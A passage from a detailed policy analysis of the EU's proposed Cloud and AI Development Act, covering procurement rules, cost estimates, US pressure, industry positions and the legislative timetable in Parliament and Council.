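They could instead copy the proposed Chips Act 2.0, which treats companies from GPA countries as "domestic". An American or Japanese component would then earn the same points as a European one. This would be much safer legally, but the preference would mainly disadvantage Chinese suppliers and do nothing to reduce dependence on American ones. The Commission has so far tried both to favour European technology and to respect the GPA, but for contracts the agreement covers, it probably has to choose.

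### What the restrictions might cost

Neither CCIA nor the U.S. Chamber estimates how much prices would rise, though both predict an increase, and both represent companies that would lose sales. The most detailed estimates come from the Commission, which paid for the study behind them and also has an interest in the result. A rough calculation is therefore more useful than either side's assurances.

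Public bodies in Europe spend perhaps €7 billion a year on cloud services. Suppose that each level's share of this spending matches the Commission's estimate of its share of uses, and that less competition raises prices by 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Services closed to American-owned providers | Spending affected per year | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 3 and 4 (10%) | €700 million | €175 million |
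| Levels 2, 3 and 4 (30%), if auditors read level 2 as a ban | €2.1 billion | €525 million |

Both amounts are well below the cost of moving to levels 3 and 4, which works out at €1–5 billion a year for three years on the Commission's estimate. The critics would have a stronger argument against the one-year migration deadline, which causes much of that cost, than they have about prices in general. The price effect would grow, however, as more public services moved to the cloud.

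The prediction that innovation would slow is hard to test. It is most plausible for AI, because a European provider may not be able to offer the best American models, though joint ventures and licences would reduce this effect. European services for ordinary storage and computing are similar in quality to American ones, so a ministry that had to use them would mainly lose convenience.

Three companies dominate the present market, which the critics assume is competitive. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. That law and existing rules on switching cloud provider could both reduce some lock-in without regard to nationality, and American lawyers would cite them as less restrictive alternatives. They could address high prices and long contracts,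 but neither would stop a foreign government from ordering a provider to suspend a customer.

CCIA is partly right about fragmentation. Two governments could assign different levels to the same kind of hospital database, and a provider would have to follow both decisions. But EU-wide recognition would spare the provider a separate test in each country, so countries would differ in the level buyers demand instead of in what providers must prove. Only the Commission could limit those differences, by changing a government's choice of level, and CCIA is unlikely to want it to use that power to raise levels.

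### How the United States buys its own cloud services

FedRAMP has no ban on foreign ownership, so European supporters of the Act are mostly wrong about ordinary civilian services when they reply, as they often do, that the US government restricts its own purchases too.

The Pentagon is stricter and normally requires its cloud providers to keep government data on American territory. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's systems, and the defence secretary then prohibited the practice. American officials evidently accept that a foreign government's power over a supplier's staff is a security problem.

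For classified work the United States also examines "foreign ownership, control or influence", but a foreign-owned company can still qualify if it limits its owner's power, for example by handing control to American citizens whom the government has approved. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems works under such an arrangement. Under Level 3, an American-owned provider has no comparable route unless the EU recognises the United States or a European partner takes control. Adding such a route would give the EU a better answer to the charge of discrimination, although trusted directors could not protect the parent company's software updates.

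American policy on AI is moving closer to the Act's preference for local technology. Under federal guidance, it is US policy "to buy American" in AI, and a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, refers to "American AI Systems". The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that the draft does not define the term but describes foreign systems as including those that non-US entities control. A government that writes such a clause can hardly object in principle to awarding points for European content, though its objection to excluding American cloud companies is more consistent with its own practice.

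### Threats, talks and the risk of retaliation

The American campaign began before the Act was proposed. A cable in February 2026 told diplomats to track and oppose restrictions on data crossing borders, according to CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). In July, Stanciuc's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reported a second cable, which told diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely switch off American technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* links this second cable to the backlash over the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. Reassurance was difficult so soon after the June order against Anthropic's models.

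The November cable addresses purchasing most specifically. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials and challenge rules that could exclude American companies from government contracts, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). The published accounts describe lobbying and do not mention tariffs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers some American warnings about data sovereignty legitimate because governments can use it for censorship, but notes that advocating openness also serves American cloud companies' commercial interests.

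Washington has made stronger threats over other EU digital rules. In a joint statement on tariffs in August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but they did not settle which barriers were unjustified. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules and named SAP and Mistral AI, which could both benefit from the Act, among the possible targets. By early December 2026, neither side had announced an agreement on the Act.

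A WTO complaint is the less likely response. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the losing side could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Britain and Japan have joined the EU in a substitute appeal system, but the United States has not. Even a country that won a final ruling could retaliate only by withdrawing its own commitments on public purchasing, because the GPA does not allow it to raise tariffs.

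The United States could instead act under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which lets the government impose tariffs after finding that a foreign policy is unreasonable or discriminatory, without waiting for a WTO ruling. The EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024, so a tariff increase of one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year to their cost. That is about seven times the spending that levels 3 and 4 would close to American-owned providers in the calculation above. The EU could respond with its anti-coercion law, which allows restrictions on foreign companies, including in public procurement, but such a dispute would be costly for both sides.

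This imbalance gives the United States influence over the text regardless of the GPA's terms. It also supports the Commission's argument that dependence creates political pressure. If Parliament and Council want to make concessions, the points for European content are the obvious first choice, because they have the weakest legal basis and contribute least to security.

Another American threat, though not aimed at the EU, could affect the Act's data centre goals. In November 2026 President Trump vowed to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, but did not explain how or under what legal authority, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* (2026). CCIA wants the EU to triple its capacity by attracting investment, but such a tax could discourage American investment even if the EU dropped every sovereignty rule.

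## How Gaia-X and European industry responded

Most European industry groups welcome the Act but disagree about how far it should go. Cloud providers mostly want stricter rules and more guaranteed customers. Large companies that buy from the hyperscalers would like European alternatives but don't want the law to make them switch. Telecoms operators both buy and sell cloud services, and their demands reflect that.

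### What Gaia-X promised and delivered

France and Germany presented Gaia-X in June 2020 as a joint project to reduce dependence on the hyperscalers. Gaia-X is an association in Brussels that writes common rules and labels for services that other companies run. It does not run a cloud itself, though many people expected it to become a European rival to Amazon. A carmaker could, for example, keep its designs with one provider and its production data with another, give a supplier limited access to both, and know in advance what each provider promises about security and data location.

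Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon joined Gaia-X, as did China's Alibaba and Huawei. Only European companies could sit on the board, but non-European members could take part in the working groups that drafted the technical rules. The French provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that the project had become bogged down and was reinforcing the status quo.

Scaleway's objection was reasonable, because a provider that profits when customers can't leave has little reason to write good rules on leaving. But rules for connecting clouds are of little use if the companies with 70% of the market ignore them. Politicians had promoted Gaia-X as both a common standard and a European alternative, and admitting American companies suited the first goal much better than the second.

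Gaia-X's three-level label became operational only at the group's 2025 summit, five years after the project began, according to its paper *Why the Cloud and AI Development Act Needs Trust, Governance and Interoperability*. The first providers reached the top level at that time, and OVHcloud and Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems were among the companies that helped put the scheme into practice. The European cloud association CISPE has promised up to 3,000 services that comply with the label.

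Gaia-X has done more for data sharing. Catena-X, which applies Gaia-X rules to the car industry, has around 200 participants, including BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, and about 1,000 more companies are reportedly preparing to join. However, a carmaker can share data under these rules and still rent its servers from Amazon. European providers' market share has hardly changed since 2022, and a voluntary label gave buyers little reason to switch supplier.

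The Act would give public bodies such a reason, which helps to explain why Gaia-X welcomes it and calls its own label "the most advanced operational precursor" to the four assurance levels. A role in the law would secure the label's future. In a June press release, Gaia-X's chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, also called for "trusted interdependence" instead of isolation (Gaia-X, 2026), a natural position for an association with members from outside Europe.

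### Cloud providers want a stricter law

CISPE represents companies that sell cloud infrastructure in Europe. Its members have included American companies, with Amazon helping to found it and Microsoft joining in 2025, but its public demands favour European suppliers. In March 2026, chief executives representing 25 European companies wrote to the Commission, according to CISPE's *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026). They wanted the Act to define sovereignty by control, reserve a share of public contracts for European providers and stop the anti-competitive bundling of AI with cloud services. If reserving a share was impossible, they wanted public bodies to be required at least to buy European, ensure resilience or explain why not.

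The Commission adopted the control test for levels 3 and 4 but not the reserved shares, which would probably have broken the WTO's procurement agreement. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), published the day after the proposal, praises level 3 as a robust definition and then lists what is missing:

- **A duty to look.** A public body would not have to check whether a European service exists before buying from a foreign-controlled provider. CISPE stresses that it wants a duty to look, not a duty to prefer.
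- **Honest names.** CISPE says that almost any vendor could reach levels 1 and 2, and that nobody should call those services sovereign.
- **Published audits.** Buyers should see the detailed results for each service. CISPE finds it unclear whether auditors would examine companies or services.
- **Subcontractors.** A European company could hold the contract and pass the audit while reselling the services of a foreign-controlled subcontractor that has no direct access to sensitive data.
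- **The right to challenge.** Other countries and rival providers should be able to contest a recognition.

The duty to look is the best of these ideas. It would take an official a few hours and leave the choice open, so it would be easier to defend under trade law than awarding points for European content. The concern about subcontractors is also valid, because a company without access to the data may still be able to stop the service. CISPE is less convincing on audits, because Article 17 already provides for recognising individual services, though publishing the audit results would help buyers. Letting rivals challenge a recognition could expose hidden foreign control, but a hyperscaler could use the same right to delay a small competitor.

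CISPE also exaggerates how easily American-owned providers could meet level 2, as the technology industry's own doubts suggest. Four weeks later, CISPE made the opposite complaint, warning that most independent providers could not meet the Act's conditions for sovereignty and that the Act would therefore increase dependence (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*).

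Both complaints can be right. A hyperscaler has the lawyers and auditors to pass level 1 across its catalogue. A small French provider that runs American software may lack the means to reach level 3, and would then have to compete with Amazon at level 1, where European ownership doesn't count. The Commission replied that sovereignty depends on where a service's technology was designed, developed and manufactured, not on the provider's nationality. That roughly describes the award points in Article 32, but levels 3 and 4 have a test for who controls the provider and none for where its hardware was made.

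EuroStack, a campaign for European suppliers at every layer from chips to software, goes further than CISPE. Its industry initiative, led by the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, has sought "buy European" rules since 2025, and its corporate supporters would gain from them. The initiative wanted the Commission to change the scoring in the Commission's own cloud tender to a series of tests, with EU jurisdiction as a pass-or-fail condition. The Act has a pass-or-fail test for foreign control, but only from level 3.

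The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, worries that large European firms could take most of the benefit. In its paper *Tech Sovereignty Package*, it asks the Commission to open the EuroCloud Federation to private European providers. The alliance's members would gain a sales channel, but the federation could no longer claim to share only spare public capacity, which is the argument for exempting it from procurement law.

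### Telecoms operators want customers but not obligations

On the day of the proposal, Connect Europe (2026), the association of large telecoms operators, called for public authorities to act as "lead customers" with long contracts and guaranteed capacity commitments. It also asked for looser merger rules, arguing that operators lack the scale to invest. Operators have sought such rules for years, and having fewer telecoms companies would not necessarily make cloud services cheaper.

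The association's November position paper concentrates on small edge computing sites. Connect Europe (2026) argues that acceleration zones would favour large, centralised data centres and the established companies that can afford them. It wants faster permits everywhere and a new definition of "cloud computing infrastructure" that includes edge sites. It would also prioritise edge computing over policies that concentrate capacity in zones. Its members would benefit directly, because they own thousands of telephone exchanges that they could convert into edge sites.

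The data centre association EUDCA, by contrast, welcomed the zones. Connect Europe is right that good projects outside them would not benefit from the 12-month limit, and that upgrading an existing building can be quicker than building a new one. But edge sites suit uses that need an immediate response, such as factory robots. They would help little with training AI models or storing archives, so giving them priority could slow progress towards tripling capacity.

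Telecom operators describe themselves as among the fastest-growing users of cloud and AI, and they would bear the cost if sovereignty rules applied to their own purchases. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*, Connect Europe opposes hastily extending mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services. The association thus wants the state to commit to European clouds while leaving its members free to choose their providers.

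### Business users want lower bills and free choice

German banks make the fullest case for free choice. In its *Comments Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), the German Banking Industry Committee welcomes research funding, more data centres and a graded scale of sovereignty instead of a yes-or-no label. But it wants Parliament and the Council to delete Article 31, which would let the Commission require private companies to assess and reduce their cloud risks. Banks already have to manage their dependence on suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires exit plans for important services.

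The committee is right about the overlap, and a rule giving DORA precedence would remove most of it. But deleting Article 31 altogether would also exempt power companies and hospitals, which DORA does not cover. Relying on exit plans also has a weakness. The banks say they need global technology because equivalent European services are "not yet available in all areas", above all in AI. If so, some of their exit plans may move them from one American provider to another, which would help in a technical failure but not if Washington restricted both.

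The French association Cigref, whose members are large companies and public bodies that buy IT, is more openly dissatisfied with its suppliers. ActuIA's *Cigref* reported in May 2026 that a study for the association put overcharges for cloud services and software in Europe at €140 billion a year, and that half of the IT directors could not measure the benefit of the AI features bundled into their contracts. An earlier study for Cigref put Europe's yearly spending on cloud services and software from American companies at €264 billion. The overcharge estimate is more than half that amount, so it depends heavily on what counts as a fair price.

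At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, a speaker said that digital resilience was a top concern for all of Cigref's members and that many decision-makers had long played down their dependence. Solutions Magazine's *A unified position on seven areas* reports that Cigref and Belgian, Dutch and German user associations want governments to state their ambitions for sovereignty clearly and build an open economy with a "rightful place" for European suppliers. So not all buyers defend the hyperscalers. They object to high prices as much as to compulsion, and a small pool of approved suppliers could expose them to both.

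German technology associations with both European and American members take a middle position. Bitkom supports openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework". The internet industry association eco (2026) warned against blanket exclusions before the Commission presented the text.

### Too weak or too strict

Providers and buyers mostly object to different parts of the Act. CISPE worries most about the 70% of public uses that would need only level 1, where hyperscalers could keep selling. Irion and Warso also expect the Act to preserve the status quo. The banks fear that rules written for the most sensitive uses will spread to companies that the Act does not yet bind. Requiring buyers to consider European offers for level 1 purchases would address much of CISPE's concern without taking any services away from them.

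Their interests do conflict over cost. American industry argues that the Commission has badly underestimated it. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) presents a study whose total is six times the Commission's. That implies a Commission figure of about €19 billion, more than its €3–15 billion estimate for migration to levels 3 and 4, so the comparison must include other costs. A longer migration deadline would lower the cost and give European providers more time to build what their new customers need.

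### Whether to use existing labels

Gaia-X, CISPE and the German banks want the Act to use existing schemes. CISPE asks governments to recognise any independently audited industry framework, including its own, that meets or exceeds the Commission's requirements. The banks want equivalent certificates to count and providers to reuse the same evidence for many customers.

This could save small providers money and ease the initial shortage of recognised services. But the schemes do not match exactly, since Gaia-X has three levels and the Act would have four, with their own rules on staff citizenship and source code. Full recognition would also let associations whose members sell cloud services help decide which of those services pass. It would be safer for the public authority to decide the level itself but accept evidence from a label, such as a verified data centre address or ownership record,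 so that auditors need not repeat checks already done properly.

### Whether private demand should count

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wants the Commission to consider vouchers to help small companies pay for European services. That is very different from making a bank change provider, and the market figures suggest why the difference matters. Suppose European providers hold 15% of both public and private spending, and public bodies account for €7 billion of a €61 billion market. The table shows what would happen if European providers won all the public contracts at certain levels and nothing else changed.

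| Public spending that European providers win | Their share of the whole market |
|---|---|
| No more than today | 15% |
| All of levels 3 and 4 | 16% |
| All of levels 2, 3 and 4 | 18% |
| All public spending | 25% |
| Commission's goal for 2035 | 30% |

Even if European providers won every public-sector contract, the Commission would miss its goal unless private customers also switched or public bodies moved far more of their own systems into the cloud. Vouchers avoid the legal and practical problems of forcing companies to switch, but a company might spend one on a trial and return to Microsoft when it ran out. Help with moving data and retraining staff would have a more lasting effect than a discount on the first year's bill.

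### Can European providers match the hyperscalers?

The *European Sovereign Cloud Pledge* (2025) says the European cloud industry is "ready to deliver" and has the talent and technology it needs. The German banks disagree, at least for some services, and whether the industry is ready does depend on which service a customer wants to buy.

For storage, virtual servers and ordinary databases, the providers have a good case. Their catalogues are much shorter than the hyperscalers', but a town that needs only ten services may not notice the difference. The gap is much wider in software. A study for the European Parliament, cited by EPRS, found that American firms dominate almost every major layer, and no European developer has a model that matches the leading ones.

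European companies often charge less than the hyperscalers for basic servers. OVHcloud, for instance, has long included ordinary outgoing traffic in the price of its virtual servers in Europe, while Amazon's list price for that traffic started at about $0.09 per gigabyte in 2025. But a customer can spend more overall after moving to a cheaper server. If it saves €40,000 a year on hosting but has to pay an engineer €45,000 to run a database that the hyperscaler would have managed, it loses money. Comparisons of list prices leave out these staff costs, so they make providers with fewer managed services look cheaper than they are.

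The evidence that European providers can deliver at scale is weaker than the industry suggests. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Who owns Europe’s digital future?* argues that the Commission's €180 million tender proves that European services "can deliver at scale". At €30 million a year, the tender would pay for only 15 applications like the €2 million one in the Commission's impact assessment. It shows that European providers can satisfy a demanding customer, but a national government would be a much larger customer.

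Some figures used in the campaign for European suppliers should also be read with caution. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance puts EU providers' share of their home market below 13%, slightly under Synergy's 15% for Europe. It links dependence on foreign providers to an annual outflow of over €260 billion. That is more than four times the size of the European cloud market, so most of the money must be for other things, such as software licences.

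Capital is the hardest part to match. In November 2025 the German retail group Schwarz, which owns Lidl and the cloud company Schwarz Digits, announced an €11 billion data centre in Brandenburg. That one project would cost about 30 times what OVHcloud invested in its 2025 financial year. Schwarz can take the risk partly because its own supermarkets need computing power, which gives it a large customer from the start. Most European providers have no such parent company, but public contracts could give them a large customer too.

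Guaranteed customers could make a supplier complacent. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that companies insulated from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they reach the scale the Act envisages. *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that buyers can be only as sovereign as the available supply allows. The risk is greatest at level 4, where a ministry might find only one qualified provider and have no rival offer to bargain with. At level 3, several European companies could compete for the same contract if the cost of recognition did not keep the smaller ones out.

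## The Act's path through Parliament and Council

Parliament and Council had both started work on the Act by early December 2026, but neither had settled its negotiating position. The Act (procedure 2026/0138) follows the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament therefore decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, and either institution can block the Act.

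### How the two institutions would agree on one text

1. In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member (MEP) responsible for the file, who drafts a report with proposed changes. Other MEPs table amendments, other committees may give opinions, and the lead committee votes. The full Parliament can then confirm or overturn the result.
2. In the Council, officials from the 27 governments go through the articles in a working party. Ambassadors and ministers deal with what the officials can't resolve. The outcome is usually a "general approach", the Council's negotiating position.
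3. Negotiators from Parliament and Council meet in "trilogues", with the Commission also at the table, until they have a single text.
4. Both institutions vote on that text.

Most EU laws pass this way at first reading, which has no time limit. If Parliament and the Council cannot agree, the treaties provide for a second reading and then a conciliation committee, both with deadlines. A proposal can also stall. The Commission proposed new rules on the privacy of electronic communications in January 2017 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

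Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast to adopt its position at first reading. The Council needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so four or more governments representing over 35% can block a text. An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a vote against.

Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, which resisted French ownership rules in the earlier dispute over cloud certification, have about 24% of the EU's population between them. If all three opposed the Act's ownership rules, they would need at least one more government and about another 11% of the population to block them. France has about 15%, so it would need at least three partners with another 20% to block a text it considered too weak. Germany's vote therefore matters a great deal to both sides.

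The Commission also keeps some influence. At first reading, the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's will only if all 27 governments agree. If 20 governments wanted to drop the ban on foreign control at level 3 and the Commission refused, a single government could block the change. The Commission usually accepts the compromise reached in the trilogues, but this rule makes it hard for governments to remove the proposal's central provisions on their own.

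### What Parliament has said so far

On 11 November 2026, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that MEPs want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow and compete globally. In Euronews' Spanish edition, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) said that Parliament had presented a report on the Act. At this stage a report is normally the rapporteur's draft, which other MEPs can still rewrite.

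MEPs could draw different conclusions from those two aims. One who prioritises "greater control" could support stricter assurance levels, while one who cares most about competing globally might worry that closing public contracts to American companies would invite retaliation against European exporters.

Parliament's resolution of 22 January 2026 on technological sovereignty is a better guide to where the majority might lie, although it predates the proposal and is not binding. It began as a report in the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, which adopted it by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. Committee members were concerned about excessive dependence on non-European companies in cloud infrastructure, semiconductors, AI and cybersecurity, according to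 the Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*.

That is an unusually broad majority for a report whose rapporteur, the French MEP Sarah Knafo, belongs to the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group. The Greens' lead MEP on the file, Alexandra Geese, also welcomed the January vote. According to Heise's *Digital liberation*, she argued that Europe's security is not guaranteed as long as US providers subject to laws such as the CLOUD Act hold European data.

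Knafo and Geese agree on the danger but would probably write different laws. Knafo wants deregulation, more private investment and cheaper electricity, which she would pursue by ending what she calls anti-nuclear rules. Parliament's text also endorses the principle of "Public Money, Public Code". A majority that supports sovereignty in general could easily split over open source or over environmental conditions for data centres.

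The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) acknowledges Parliament's "strong call" for more sovereignty and its demand for an industrial policy covering the whole digital value chain. The Act only partly meets Parliament's earlier requests.

| Request before the proposal | What the Act contains | Amendment that would close the gap |
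|---|---|---|
| Publish software written for public administrations under free licences (resolution) | Measures "to encourage" open source | A duty to publish newly commissioned code, with exceptions for security |
| Host sensitive data in Europe (Knafo) | EU location as the rule, but public bodies may allow exceptions below level 4 | No exceptions for sensitive data at any level |
| Support European companies through public procurement (Knafo) | Points for European content in tenders for innovative services | Points in ordinary cloud tenders too, at greater legal risk under trade rules |
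| A €10 billion European Sovereign Tech Fund (discussed before the vote) | No comparable fund | None in the Act alone, since the money depends on the EU's long-term budget |

The duty to publish code looks the most achievable of these, because Parliament has already endorsed the principle and it doesn't discriminate between suppliers by nationality.

### The Council under the Irish presidency

Governments were discussing the Act well before there was a text. They had until 25 July 2025 to comment on the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the digital decade* (2025). On 30 September the Council's telecoms working party discussed the Act itself, using a discussion note in which the Council presidency said it expected the Act to become "a central instrument" of EU digital policy. The conclusions followed in December 2025 and included a call for common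 criteria for sovereign cloud services.

The Commission formally proposed the Act at the end of Cyprus's six-month Council presidency. Telecoms ministers met six days later. The Council of the EU's record of the meeting, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026), lists a general approach on a digital wallet for businesses and progress on the cybersecurity package and the Digital Networks Act.

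Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July. Its programme calls the Act "a key pillar of the EU's approach to digital sovereignty", but it aims only for a progress report by the end of 2026, according to Karniyevich and Fazlioglu (2026), in *The EU's proposed CADA*. A progress report describes the discussions and the points still open, without committing governments to anything. The business wallet went from proposal to general approach in about seven months. To match that, governments would have to agree on the Act very early in 2027, which seems unlikely given its 48 articles and a dispute over ownership.

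Lithuania will hold the Council presidency in the first half of 2027 and Greece in the second, so they will probably have to do most of the negotiating. Ireland's modest aim may also reflect a crowded agenda. The Irish presidency calls timely agreement on the EU's 2028–2034 budget an "overarching priority". *EU Policy Update June 2026* (2026), published by CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, lists the Act, the Digital Networks Act and the business wallet among the files Ireland wanted to advance.

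Ireland also has its own interest in the Act. The consultancy DeHavilland points out that Ireland hosts the European operations of some of the largest technology companies, and an Irish authority might end up supervising several hyperscalers under the Act. A presidency is supposed to be a neutral chair, but it sets the agenda and drafts compromises, so a slow start under Ireland could suit the companies that object to the proposal. A slow start could also have an innocent explanation, since governments need time to study rules that would affect thousands of their own contracts.

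### Where governments might divide

Propp found that most of the governments that resisted ownership rules for cloud certificates have since moved towards the French position. The Dutch government has even blocked the American purchase of Solvinity. There may well be a qualified majority for some ownership rule, but it is unclear how many services that majority would want the rule to cover. A government can block one takeover without wanting to exclude American providers from a tenth of public uses.

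The definition of sovereignty that EPRS cites, used by the Commission's own research centre, combines "strategic independence" with "remaining open and connected to global networks". Both sides could cite this definition, with a French official stressing independence and a Danish official stressing openness.

Companies and campaigners have been more specific than governments about the changes they want. The table lists their main demands on the provisions that Parliament and Council are most likely to amend.

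| Commission's text | Pressure for stricter rules | Pressure for a more open market |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign control allowed at levels 1 and 2, banned at levels 3 and 4 with one exception | CISPE: tighter rules on subcontractors, and no "sovereign" label for levels 1 and 2 | CCIA: technical security criteria instead of ownership |
| Public bodies must use the levels; the Commission could later extend duties to private companies | Warso and Irion: let public bodies require higher levels for reasons beyond public order | German banks: delete the article on private companies |
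| Commission may open level 3 to associated countries | Irion: public consultation and a published assessment of each country | techUK: work towards recognition of Britain |
| Points for European content in innovative tenders | CISPE: a duty to check for European offers before buying foreign ones | CCIA and the U.S. Chamber: no advantage based on where suppliers come from |
| Common sustainability indicators for data centres, without minimum values | Many public authorities: clear EU-level environmental requirements | Connect Europe: faster permits outside the zones too |

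Demands in the same row are sometimes compatible. Parliament and Council could recognise Britain after publishing a full assessment of it, or combine faster permits everywhere with minimum standards for energy and water. Compromise on ownership is harder, because a company controlled from Seattle either can or can't compete for a level 3 contract. Negotiators could keep the ban but limit the number of uses that need level 3, which would let France defend the principle and more market-minded governments restrict its reach.

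Level 1 may divide Parliament and the Council more than level 3. Governments could argue that a minimum for every public purchase goes beyond their 2025 conclusions, which the impact assessment ties to highly critical uses. MEPs who share Geese's view would object that level 1 is too weak, since an American provider can qualify and keep holding most public data.

Levels 2 to 4 rely on an EU cybersecurity certificate for cloud services that does not yet exist, which negotiators also have to address. In its final opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to describe the scheme's "implementation uncertainties" in more detail. Parliament and Council could write a single temporary standard into the Act so that providers would not depend on different national schemes in the meantime.

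### Advisory opinions and national parliaments

The treaties require Parliament and Council to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, on laws with the Act's two legal bases. Parliament and Council do not have to follow the committee's recommendations. The committee was still drafting its opinion in August 2026. It was applying its "Youth Test", which brings a youth organisation into the drafting, and several youth organisations had chosen ESDN Youth to represent them.

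The European Data Protection Supervisor advises on EU proposals that affect personal data. Its advice on the Act would be most useful for level 1, where a foreign-controlled provider could hold pupils' or social security records without proving that it can resist a foreign order.

Each national parliament can object within eight weeks that the EU is legislating on something better left to member states. If the objections amount to a third of the parliaments' combined votes, the Commission has to review its proposal, though it may keep it unchanged. The Austrian Parliament's document list shows that it received the proposal and its impact assessment on 3 June 2026, the day the Commission presented them.

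A national parliament that wanted to object would probably have started with the Commission's power to overrule a government's choice of assurance level. The duty to designate at least one data centre zone is less intrusive because governments would choose the location. The eight-week period for objections had ended by December, so national parliaments now have to influence the Act through their ministers, some of whom need parliamentary backing before they vote in the Council.

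### When an agreement could come

The European Commission expects negotiations to finish in late 2027, about 18 months after its proposal. Karniyevich and Fazlioglu caution that the substance and timeline could still "change materially". Three earlier digital laws give a rough check on the Commission's date.

| Earlier law | Proposal to political agreement | Agreement on the Act at that pace | Entry into force at that pace |
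|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act of 2023 | 14 months | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| Data Act | 16 months | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| AI Act | 32 months | January 2029 | September 2029 |

The Data Act is probably the closest comparison, since it also regulates cloud providers and limits foreign governments' access to data. Based on its timeline, late 2027 is realistic. But the Council reached its general approach on the first Chips Act about ten months after the proposal. To match that pace, it would need to reach one on this Act by around April 2027, under the Lithuanian presidency.

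The AI Act took much longer, partly because general-purpose chatbots appeared halfway through and legislators had to write new rules for them. The Cloud and AI Development Act could be delayed for a similar reason. After the American order in June against Anthropic's models, MEPs may want to add rules on AI models, which the Commission deliberately left out.

A delay as long as the AI Act's would bring the proposal close to the next European elections, due in June 2029. If Parliament hadn't voted by then, newly elected MEPs would have to decide whether to continue their predecessors' work, and a new rapporteur might reopen points already settled.

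### The calendar after adoption

Lawyers and translators normally need several months to check an agreed text in all the EU's official languages before the final votes and publication. The Act would enter into force twenty days after publication, and most of its deadlines run from its entry into force. The table shows these deadlines for two possible dates of entry into force. January 2028 would be soon after an agreement in 2027, and January 2029 is the later date in the Commission's estimates.

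| Step | Months after entry into force | In force January 2028 | In force January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments designate acceleration zones | 6 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| The Act applies; governments have their authorities, first risk assessments and national strategies ready | 12 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Governments report their risk assessments to the Commission | Up to 15 | April 2029 | April 2030 |
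| Public bodies finish moving to services at the required level | Up to 24, counting from the assessment | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| Governments repeat their risk assessments | 36 | January 2031 | January 2032 |
| Commission completes its first review | 60, four years after the Act applies | January 2033 | January 2034 |

By month 12, each government would have to set up or choose a supervisory authority, assess the risks of all its cloud-based activities and write a strategy. Malta would have the same deadline as Germany. It would make more sense to set up or choose the authority first, because it could then help with the risk assessments. Parliament and Council could move the assessments back by six months without delaying anything that data centre developers need.

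The data centre measures would take longer to show results. If a developer applied for its permits on the day the Act started to apply, waited the full 12 months and built for 24, its data centre would open in January 2032 or January 2033. This assumes that the government had already issued the baseline permit and that the site had power. The first review could then draw on at most about a year of operating experience, although the Commission could judge much earlier whether permits were being issued faster.

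The Act might take effect later in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These three countries take part in the EU's internal market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The European Commission marked the proposal as relevant to the EEA, but the Act would bind them only after a separate joint decision, which can take years. Until then, a Norwegian-owned cloud provider could count as foreign-controlled and be excluded from level 3, even though Norway applies most of the EU's market rules. A short clause treating EEA companies as European from the start would prevent this.

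## How far the Act turns EU digital policy towards industrial policy

Many read the sovereignty package as a sign that the EU, after a decade of writing rules for technology companies, now wants to build technology itself. The economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik define industrial policy by its aim of changing what an economy produces for some public purpose, so subsidies, permit rules and public contracts can all qualify. The Act clearly meets that definition, because the Commission wants European cloud providers to double their market share, but this doesn't mean the Act would lead to much being built.

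### What the Act would use instead of money

| Tool | Articles | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money, computing time and special status for projects | 3–6, 8–9, 14 | Existing and future EU programmes, national budgets |
| Faster permits | 10–13 | National and local authorities |
| Public purchasing and sharing | 29–30, 32–40 | Public bodies |
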